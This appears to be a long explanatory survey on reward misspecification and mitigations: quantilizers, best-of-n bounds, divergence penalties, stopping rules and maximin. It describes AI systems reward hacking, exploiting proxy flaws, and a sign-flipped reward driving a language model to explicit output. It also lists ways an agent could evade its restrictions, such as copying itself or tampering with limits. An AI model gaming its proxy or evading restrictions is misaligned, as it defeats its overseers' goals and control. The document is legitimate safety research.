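Random or very simple behaviour is safe in this model because causing a disaster takes skill. A coding agent that acted at random would rarely get a software change accepted, let alone black out a region. An agent is dangerous when it understands its environment well enough to reach rare outcomes but has too little information about which of them are good.

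It follows that a less capable agent may do better. To represent limited capability, Marklund and colleagues let the agent choose a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ · E[U] − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, states that even if the proxy may contain only a tiny amount of information, some proxy and some λ give an average V above V₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

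A small λ shifts probability slightly towards policies with a higher U. The average V then changes by about λ times the covariance between U and V under P₀, so it rises if the two are positively correlated there. For example, suppose that of a million ordinary policies, half have U = 0 and V = 0.6, and the other half have U = 1 and V = 1. One more policy exploits a flaw in the proxy and has U = 10 and V = 0.

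| Optimisation pressure λ | Average V |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 |
| 2.0 | 0.01 |

The agent chooses the exploit about 1 per cent of the time when λ is 1 and 99 per cent of the time when λ is 2. Theorem 3 guarantees that a useful λ exists for some proxy, but it does not provide a method for finding it, and in this example the average V rises until shortly before the collapse.

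### How strong are the assumptions?

The gap between V₀ and m is an assumption of the model, supported by examples such as the robot. The assumption is plausible for systems that start out harmless, but less plausible for a system that already controls something dangerous, because a random action could then do serious damage.

The size of the information requirement is also uncertain. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the requirement in the theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. In the simplified version with T = 0.5, each group requires about 4 bits if one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and only 19 bits if one in a trillion is. The requirement reaches terabytes per group only if safe outcomes are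 almost inconceivably rare. They may be that rare among complete histories of events, most of which would be meaningless noise, but the theorem does not establish this.

With 4 bits per group and a billion groups, the total would be 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. Choosing the better of two replies conveys at most one bit, so designers would need at least 4 billion such choices. Gao and colleagues trained the largest proxies in their experiments on 90,000 choices. But ordinary text also contains information about what people value, and developers train language models on far more than 500 megabytes of text.

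Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Real preferences are correlated, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Theorem 2 therefore lets outcomes form clusters, where V is the same within each cluster and independent between clusters. The requirement now depends on how easily an agent can reach some outcome in a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that it stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But if people could describe a broad cluster of safe outcomes that an agent could almost always reach, p would be close to 1 and a few bits might be enough.

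Both theorems also assume that the agent can infer nothing about what is good from what is attainable. But people have long shaped their surroundings to suit them, so the present state of the world is evidence about what they want. An agent that used this evidence, or asked questions as it went along, would not fit the model. The researchers suggest continually learning preferences as a possible solution. They also note that developers usually stop training a system before they deploy it, and that nobody has established when such a system would behave as if it were maximising a fixed objective.

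Neither this model nor the resource model can show whether optimisation would lead to human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that humanity would die out if a system pushed almost any stated goal to its limit. They take no position on whether it is true. Instead, they set out what a model must contain to test the usual argument for it:

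- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" are not basic building blocks. A model whose only two actions are "help" and "harm" is useless for this purpose.
- The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has some way around the restrictions on it. It might act through other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or use effects that its designers did not know about.
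- The modellers have at least tried to represent reality fairly accurately.

A rigorous proof also requires that experts can find the agent's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except this one. Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting them all would be too complex for proofs. Experiments might require building the systems people are worried about. The researchers conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

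The resource model fails the first condition because its attributes are the things people value. The information model assigns values to abstract outcomes and contains no bodies, machines or restrictions. The theorems are still useful for narrower questions, such as when leaving something out of an objective is harmful. Kovarik and colleagues allow for this approach, since they think the problem might be split into parts simple enough to study separately. They also note that their hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable.

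### Does a capable agent have to maximise a score?

Both models assume an agent that finds whatever scores highest. In *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) accepts that such an agent would exploit almost any scoring rule, but denies that capable agents have to work this way.

The follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, illustrates the difference with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. As he becomes cleverer, he has a growing incentive to find plans that earn high ratings without work, so her judgement would have to be reliable for every plan he could imagine. The other child wants to work hard. He has no reason to look for plans that would fool his own judgement, because they would lead him to work less.

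On this view, an agent's values guide its search but are not the target, so they can be imperfect without causing disaster. For example, a person who likes sweets does not search through every possible experience for the one that would most strongly trigger that liking. An agent that can reason about its own thinking would also avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it.

Several readers disagreed. One argued that searching for high-scoring plans may be too useful to give up, in which case researchers will have to make it safe. Another argued that an agent that searched less thoroughly would lose to one that searched everything. Turner replied that searching everything is wasteful, because the agent must also protect its scoring rule from the misleading plans it generates. Turner reported usually considering at most three plans at a time.

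The second reader also said that people do not search every possible plan either, yet they still invent cults and dangerous ideologies. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might find just as many dangerous ideas. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas and became more concerned about how common they are, but he still argued that an agent that looks for flaws in its own scoring rule is in a much worse position.

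Turner's objection shows that the theorems do not apply to every capable agent. It leaves open how developers can give a system the right values, and Turner acknowledges that the second child would be deadly with bad ones. Developers also still apply their own pressure towards high scores. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring reply regardless of the model's goals, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well.

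### Outcomes that minimise the goal

An agent with the wrong objective usually harms people as a side effect, whereas a malicious agent would try to make V as low as possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares such side effects to cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but probably much better for them than deliberate torture.

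They therefore measure harm on a scale between two reference points that do not involve malice. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world in a random state. If these values were 100 and 0, an agent that left people with 70 would have lost them 30 per cent of the difference. A robot that knocks over a vase would leave them slightly below 100, while the worst possible outcome could be far below 0.

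The most direct way for a system to aim at the worst case by accident is for someone to reverse a sign. This happened at OpenAI during the experiments that Ziegler and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The team was training a language model to continue pieces of text with positive sentiment, using a reward learned from human ratings and a penalty on KL divergence. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was to maximise

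−E[U] − β · KL.

Training therefore pushed the model towards the lowest reward while keeping its output close to natural language. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as workers on Toyota's production lines can.

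Training data can also reverse a preference without any bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial replies in which the preferred reply was harmful. The reward models then tended to favour harmful replies to general questions as well. This did not happen when both medical replies were sound and the preferred one was only more polite. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs showed a much weaker effect. The researchers chose the harmful labels on purpose, so the experiment shows how far such a preference can spread but doesn't measure how often it would arise by accident.

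A reversed objective minimises the proxy U, which may be very different from minimising the true value V, because an imperfect proxy can fail at its lowest values as well as its highest. If the system that counts smiles had its sign reversed, it would aim for a world without smiles, and an empty world would meet that goal. To find the worst possible outcome, a system would need an accurate description of what people most want to avoid.

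Yudkowsky based a design principle on this in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. A system that contains an exact copy of V is only a small change away from one that maximises −V. The copy of V would also identify the worst outcome for the system, so anyone who wanted to extort something from it would know what to threaten.

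A designer could try to limit the harm from a sign flip by adding a decoy to the objective. The objective could specify that the worst possible event is a particular meaningless code appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the system would fill the universe with such papers, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. But before any flip, a capable system would realise that anyone would make the papers only because its objective includes them, so it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built. A better decoy would be some otherwise unimportant event that was going to happen anyway.

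Yudkowsky prefers to build early systems for limited tasks, without giving them a full description of human values, especially of outcomes worse than death. People who label training examples could put "dead" and "worse than dead" in the same category. One drawback, noted by a reader of the entry, is that such a system would not prefer death to the worse outcome if those were the only options. Another reader doubted that a system could learn what people value without also learning what they dislike. The proposal also conflicts with the most obvious solution to the resource problem, which is to put everything people value into the objective.

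Yudkowsky considers these outcomes much less likely than extinction, because most simple objectives would lead a system to kill people rather than keep them alive in misery. The entry gives no probability, but argues that even a very small one is worth reducing when the outcome is so bad.

Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, discusses a wider group of "near misses", in which a system's values are almost right and the result is worse than if nobody had tried to align it. One example is the reversed sign, which Tomasik calls a toy example and hopes is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory could protect against a random change to a single bit, and independent teams could check each other's work. But people do make such mistakes. In 2016, a staff member on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which gave hackers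 access to the campaign chairman's account.

Tomasik considers a second example slightly more realistic. People ask a system to create as many happy minds as possible, but its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from severe mental illness. Each region of space would contain much less suffering than if the objective's sign were reversed, because the system would not be optimising for suffering.

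Giving a system the aim of reducing suffering could be risky because of near misses, such as a reversed sign in its objective. Suppose the future will otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A system that worked perfectly would prevent that millionth, while one with the sign reversed would create all the suffering that is physically possible. If the chance of a reversal were more than one in a million, adding the aim would do more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and does not estimate the real chance.

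The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to align a system, and zero if alignment succeeds completely, so it must peak somewhere in between. Tomasik does not claim to know which side of the peak current research is on, or whether near misses would cause more suffering overall than systems with completely alien goals.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for achieving the opposite of a goal, and applies it to people, institutions and machines. Direct pessimization happens when an opponent deliberately does whatever will hurt someone most, for example to carry out a threat. Indirect pessimization happens when the ideas or tools that someone develops for a goal make the opposite easier to achieve. Ngo counts the reversed reward at OpenAI as indirect, since the objective had to exist before it could be reversed. Perverse pessimization happens when a group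 sabotages its own stated aim, perhaps because its members would lose status if the problem went away.

Ngo describes pessimization as a surprisingly common way for ambitious projects to fail, but does not estimate how likely an AI system is to minimise human values. Examples from institutions are weak evidence of that likelihood, because institutions that work against their own aims tend to lose influence, and people who deliberately harm others risk retaliation. Neither limit applies to a program whose objective has a reversed sign, unless someone is watching it and can stop it.

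## Can optimising less hard limit the damage?

Edge instantiation happens because a maximiser takes the highest-scoring option, however strange it is. Designers could instead build a system that favours high scores but stays close to behaviour they already trust.

### How a quantilizer works

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It picks at random from the top fraction q of a base policy's actions, ranked by the proxy. The base policy might be a model of what people would do in the same situation. The procedure has four steps:

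1. List the actions that the base policy might take, with the probability Q(a) of each action a.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy value U(a).
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until their probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total above q, keep only part of its probability.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and pick an action at random.

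With q = 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, but only over actions the base policy might take.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The following table adds invented numbers to this example, where X is the amount by which the proxy overstates the goal.

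| Plan | U | X | Base policy | Maximiser | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and profit from it | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Trade with unusual skill | 20 | 0 | 4% | 0% | 40% |
| Trade well | 10 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 59.99% |
| Trade as usual | 5 | 0 | 75.999% | 0% | 0% |

The maximiser always causes a crash, so its V is −900. The quantilizer raises the average V from 6.6 to 13.9 but makes a crash ten times as likely.

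Ten is the limit for any action when q = 0.1. Step 4 multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so the quantilizer's probability P(a) satisfies

P(a) ≤ Q(a)/q.

If X is never negative, we can multiply both sides by X(a) and add up over all actions:

E_P[X] = Σ P(a)·X(a) ≤ Σ Q(a)·X(a)/q = E_Q[X]/q.

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it is under the base policy. In the table, it is 0.01 under the base policy (0.00001 × 1,000), so the limit with q = 0.1 is 0.1, and the quantilizer reaches exactly that. The proof doesn't require knowing which actions have hidden costs.

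A simpler way to optimise less hard is to accept any action that scores above some threshold. But building a second agent that maximises the score may be a good way to pass the threshold. A quantilizer would rarely build such an agent if the base policy almost never does.

### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Suppose designers know only that the hidden harm, X, is never negative and averages at most k under the base policy. Any strategy has some action whose probability it raises most relative to the base policy, by a factor r. In the worst case, all the hidden harm comes from that action, and the strategy's expected harm is r·k. If the strategy ever takes an action that the base policy never takes, its worst-case expected harm has no limit.

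A strategy can therefore guarantee a cost of at most k/q only if it keeps every factor at or below 1/q. Among such strategies, the quantilizer has the highest average U because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. So the best guaranteed V always comes from a quantilizer with some value of q.

The best q depends on how much U there is to gain. In the next table, the base policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is 0.01.

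| q | Average U | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

As q shrinks, the limit on damage grows in proportion to 1/q, while the average U rises much more slowly. A designer who didn't know k could easily choose a q that was far too small.

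### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the proxy never understates the goal. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without that assumption. It calls the part of V that the proxy leaves out "implicit reward", which is −X in the notation used here. The average implicit reward under the base policy is at least −k in every case.

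| What designers know about the implicit reward | Best strategy | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|
| It is never above c | Quantilizer | Quantilizer's average U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| It is never below −c | Maximise U, or imitate | Highest U − c, or base policy's average U − k |
| It has no limit either way | Imitate | Base policy's average U − k |

Taylor's theorem is the case where c = 0. A positive c weakens the guarantee because a quantilizer may stop taking ordinary actions that have benefits the proxy misses. For example, a human trader might occasionally report a colleague's fraud. Reporting fraud earns no money, so an agent that copies only the most profitable behaviour might never do it.

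If losses have a limit but benefits do not, designers should either maximise U or imitate, whichever has the better guarantee. A quantilizer with q between 0 and 1 can incur the same loss c as the maximiser while achieving a lower U.

If hidden harms and benefits can be arbitrarily large, only imitating the base policy is safe. Suppose the base policy takes two actions equally often, one with a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other with a hidden benefit of 1,000, so that they cancel out on average. If the harmful action scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and loses 1,000. The same example works with any number in place of 1,000, so no limit on the quantilizer's loss can be guaranteed.

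It is hard to say which case applies to a powerful system. For a narrow task, designers may reasonably expect few hidden benefits. A system with wide influence could have large unforeseen benefits or harms, and then the theory favours imitation.

### Experiments with quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reports an early test on a small grid. One, two or four squares gave a true reward of 0.9, while a faulty square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty square. A quantilizing agent observed similar rewards but earned much more true reward, with more variation between runs. The best setting for the quantilizing agent depended on the number of good squares, which a designer might not know.

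Carey tested three harder tasks. In each, a neural network learned to imitate either all of the human players' demonstrations or only those with the highest proxy scores. For comparison, a reinforcement learning agent maximised the proxy.

| Task | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
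| Make a simulated robot hop forwards | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Play pinball without a known trick | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizers achieved a higher V than the maximiser in all three tasks, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the car and pinball tasks. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger q did not. The paper's abstract is therefore too favourable when it reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

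Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, because using the trick could only lower V. One likely problem is a shortage of data, since the top 1 per cent of 380 games is about four, compared with 38 demonstrations in the hopping task. A smaller q did not reliably raise the pinball score, so the network probably had not learned to play like the best players. The theorem does not cover a network that only approximates a quantilizer.

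### Best-of-n has a similar limit

An action can win best-of-n only if it appears among the n draws. The probability of this is at most n·Q(a), so

P(a) ≤ n·Q(a),

and the earlier proof works with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, though it gains less from it. With normally distributed scores, its average U is 1.54 rather than 1.75.

If the expected hidden cost is 0.01 under the base policy, the limit is 0.04 for best-of-4, 10 for best-of-1,000 and 600 for best-of-60,000. If the cost is the probability of a harmful reply, the limit is useless once n reaches 100, because a probability can't exceed 1. This argument can establish the safety of a large search only if harm is extremely rare under the base policy.

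### KL penalties

Developers of language models more often penalise KL divergence from the base policy. This limits the average of log(P/Q) under the new policy P, where Q is the base policy. It doesn't limit the ratio for each action, so one rare action can become far more likely while adding little to the penalty.

In the stock market example, suppose a policy may diverge from the base policy by up to 0.1 nats. A quantilizer with this divergence would keep the top 90 per cent of actions and make a crash at most 1.1 times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence could cause a crash 1.6 per cent of the time, about 1,600 times as often as the base policy. Its expected hidden cost would be about 16 instead of 0.01. Heavy-tailed error allows huge proxy scores at a tiny divergence for the same reason: a small divergence still permits a large relative increase in the probability of rare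 events.

A penalty can still limit the ratio if the scores have a limited range. The policy that maximises E[U] − β·KL reweights replies by e^(U/β), so it makes no reply more than e^(R/β) times as likely as before, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000.

Chi-squared divergence punishes large ratios more heavily. It is the average of P/Q under the new policy, minus 1, and for a quantilizer it is typically 1/q − 1. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind to choose among replies that pass a proxy safety check, after clipping the reward scores to a fixed range. The best policy multiplies each reply's probability by

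(U − λ)/β,

or by zero if U is below λ, where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since λ is at least the lowest score minus β, the factor cannot exceed 1 + R/β. With the same R and β as before, this is 11 rather than 22,000.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that limiting chi-squared divergence can also guarantee an improvement in V. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the base policy, and measure the changes in U and V in standard deviations under that policy. Then

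gain in V ≥ (1/r) · [gain in U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

For example, let r be 0.8. If U rises by 1 when the divergence χ² is 1, V must rise by at least 0.5. If U rises by 1.5 when the divergence is 9, the formula allows V to fall by about 0.4.

The theorem holds whatever the error looks like, as long as the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. But r is hard to know. In the stock market example, the true correlation is 0.70, but a sample of several thousand actions would very probably include no crash and show a perfect correlation. The calculated penalty would then be zero.

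### Stopping before the goal declines

Another option is to stop optimising the proxy before V starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in their experiments, but they could find the peak only because they could measure V. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for when V is unknown.

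A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. If each action in each state has a fixed reward, a policy's total reward is the sum of its frequencies weighted by those rewards. U and V therefore each increase steadily in one fixed direction through the shape.

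Suppose U increases towards the east and V towards the north-east, 45° apart. Training starts inside the shape and moves east, so both rise. Once it reaches a face, it can only move along that face. If the face runs 30° south of east, each unit of movement still raises V by 0.26. If it runs 60° south of east, each unit raises U by 0.5 but lowers V by 0.26.

This is why the decline can begin suddenly even though neither reward has changed. It resembles the earlier example of a circle that excludes some combinations of U and V. As training continues, each new face turns the path further from the direction in which U increases. This slows the rise in U and makes the path more likely to turn away from V too.

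To see how often V declines, the researchers tested several kinds of small simulated environment, including grids, trees and networks with random transitions. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions, and produced 30,400 data points. V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

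The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the directions of U and V. Training should stop when

gain in U per unit of movement < sin θ × the steepest possible gain.

In the example, sin 45° is 0.71 and the steepest possible gain is 1. Training can continue along the face at 30°, where the gain in U is 0.87, but should stop at the face at 60°, where the gain is only 0.5, because going further would make at least one goal within the allowed angle decline.

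The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The rule stops if any possible V would fall, even if the actual V would rise. If V had increased towards the south-east in the example, sliding along the 60° face would have raised it by 0.97 per unit.

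Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective that does not depend on following one training path. It rewards movement in the direction of U and subtracts tan θ times any movement at right angles to U. The policy that maximises this objective has the highest worst-case V when V could be any goal within the angle θ of U.

Both methods fail if θ is set too small, and can then do as badly as ordinary optimisation. Designers might estimate the angle by paying experts to judge some outcomes, but experts can judge only the outcomes they see. The method also needs the frequencies of actions and states, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

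### Costs that build up over many decisions

A limit on each decision may not limit a whole sequence of decisions. Suppose a disaster takes six particular steps in a row, and the base policy takes each step 10 per cent of the time. The base policy causes the disaster once in a million attempts. If those steps have the highest proxy scores, an agent that applies q = 0.1 to every decision will take all six and cause the disaster every time.

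Applying q = 0.1 once, to complete plans, would keep the probability to one in 100,000. But the agent could then choose only from the top tenth of complete plans, which might be a small improvement on a long task. MIRI reports Taylor's earlier finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The problem arises when the hidden harm from one decision depends on other decisions. If it does not, the total harm grows at most tenfold.

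KL penalties on individual actions have a similar problem. In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a system gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the insulin's cost. Giving slightly less each time hardly changes the probability of any single action, but it eventually moves patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalise changes in how often the system reaches each state, as well as in how it acts there.

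The table shows V in four simulated environments, where higher numbers are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
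| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse but improved little or not at all on the base policy. The other penalty gave clear gains. In a fifth test, a language model wrote single replies, a setting where penalties on actions and on states are equivalent. The base policy scored 16.37, KL divergence 16.81, and chi-squared divergence slightly higher at 16.94.

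These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could identify only because they knew V. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) questions whether a suitable strength always exists. For each of four small grid environments, it looks for a penalty strength that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that exploits the proxy.

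In the Rocks & Diamonds environment, no such strength existed in any of ten runs, whichever divergence and type of policy the researchers used. In the tomato environment, at most three runs in ten had one. In the Absent Supervisor environment, the proportion of runs with one ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. A policy that does the task much better than the starting policy may have to differ from it as much as a cheating policy does, in which case the penalty does not distinguish between the two.

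### Can designers trust the base policy?

Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe even though nobody has checked the apples. But they ask where a trustworthy heap would come from. If 1 per cent of the base policy's actions are harmful and these score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always do harm.

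An obvious choice for the base policy is a model that imitates trusted people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to such a model may not keep a system close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent because it cannot rule the action out. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. If a system copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from the system to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the system to the people is infinite.

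Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. The argument runs as follows:

- Take any hypothesis that fits the data. Construct another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that people will do whatever maximises the proxy.
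- The data cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, because the event has not happened yet.
- If the new hypothesis takes only Δ more bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
- Once the event happens, an agent can therefore switch to maximising the proxy for a single KL cost of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and making it would add about 14 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. More training data rules out some events, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

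Limiting the ratio prevents the switch more reliably here than limiting KL divergence. A quantilizer that applied q = 0.1 to complete plans would make the switch at most once in 100,000 attempts, while a policy with the same divergence, 2.3 nats, could make it about 20 per cent of the time.

To test part of the argument, the researchers trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. The proxy was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5.

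The agent used much of its budget to start this pattern and little to continue it. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student's worries with repeated silence, although a 10-nat budget might seem to rule out anything much rarer than that, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model above the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent.

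The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, unhelpful behaviour with little KL divergence. It does not test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and because saying nothing is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising the reward. The harm in the experiment was also mild.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any hypothesis about the trusted people that is still plausible. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. Any policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator then also stays within that budget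 relative to the trusted people.

The need for help falls towards zero over time. However, nobody knows how to build a practical version. The researchers hesitate to recommend a group of ordinary models as a substitute where catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important hypothesis.

### Tasks that the base policy almost never completes

Even a very safe base policy may help little with a hard task. Suppose people would solve a problem in one attempt in a billion. To have an even chance of solving it, a quantilizer must make success 500 million times as likely, so 1/q must be at least 500 million. The expected hidden cost could then grow by the same factor. The guarantee would be useful only if the base policy's expected cost were well below one in 500 million.

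This limit applies to any strategy that relies only on closeness to the base policy, because Taylor's theorem shows that no other strategy has a better worst case. Designers can avoid the limit by learning more about where the hidden costs are, or by finding a base policy that is safe and better at the task. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach may restrict superhuman performance, and aim for a system that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

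### Recent attempts to build such systems

A developer can approximate a quantilizer for single replies without new training. A reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, suggests sampling replies from a language model to estimate the cutoff score for the top fraction q of its replies, then drawing new replies until one exceeds that cutoff. This takes about 1/q draws on average. Another reader thinks such a system should be easy to build now but expects it to perform too poorly to be useful.

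More recent methods also change how a system selects from its samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. It also proves that, even with the ideal n, the method is optimal only under strict conditions on how well the base policy covers good replies. The paper proposes a more cautious method that accepts each sample with a probability based on its score. In theory, drawing more samples never makes this method's results worse.

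*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty is small for typical replies and large for unusual ones, where extremal Goodhart is most likely, and it should keep the adjusted score from exceeding V. However, a reply that is unusual because it is excellent may also be rejected.

None of these methods trains an agent to respect a limit such as 1/q over a long task. In a 2026 discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher behind a proposal for risk-averse AI said that training a quantilizer was still an open problem.

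## Can a system be built to optimise for the worst case?

Quantilizers and divergence penalties optimise one proxy and limit how far a system can go in pursuit of it. A designer who is unsure what the proxy stands for could instead keep a set of plausible goals and choose the option whose worst result across that set is best. This rule is maximin. For a set G of goals, it chooses the option a that achieves

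max over a of [ min over V in G of V(a) ].

If the true goal is in G, the result will be at least as good as the worst score the designer calculated for the chosen option.

Suppose a designer considers three goals and gives them weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Weighted average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.35 | 4 |
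| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average favours A, but maximin favours B. Suppose the designer thinks of a fourth possible goal, under which B scores −1 and doing nothing still scores 0. B's worst score falls to −1, so maximin favours doing nothing, whatever the weight of the fourth goal, even one in a million.

Maximin also depends on where each scale starts. If we add 30 to every score under goal 3, A scores 10 under all three original goals, B's worst score is 5, and maximin chooses A. The differences between the options don't change, so A still has the higher average by the same margin. The scores therefore need a common reference point, such as a score of zero for doing nothing.

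A quantilizer is also a maximin choice over the possible hidden costs of each action. Karwowski and colleagues' objective is maximin over the goals within a given angle of the proxy. Other methods construct the set of goals differently.

### Inferring the goals from the proxy

Designers usually write a proxy with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the proxy as evidence about the goal rather than a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

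P(U | V) ∝ exp(b · average V of the behaviour that U produces in training).

The constant b represents how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal V, given the proxy U that the designer chose.

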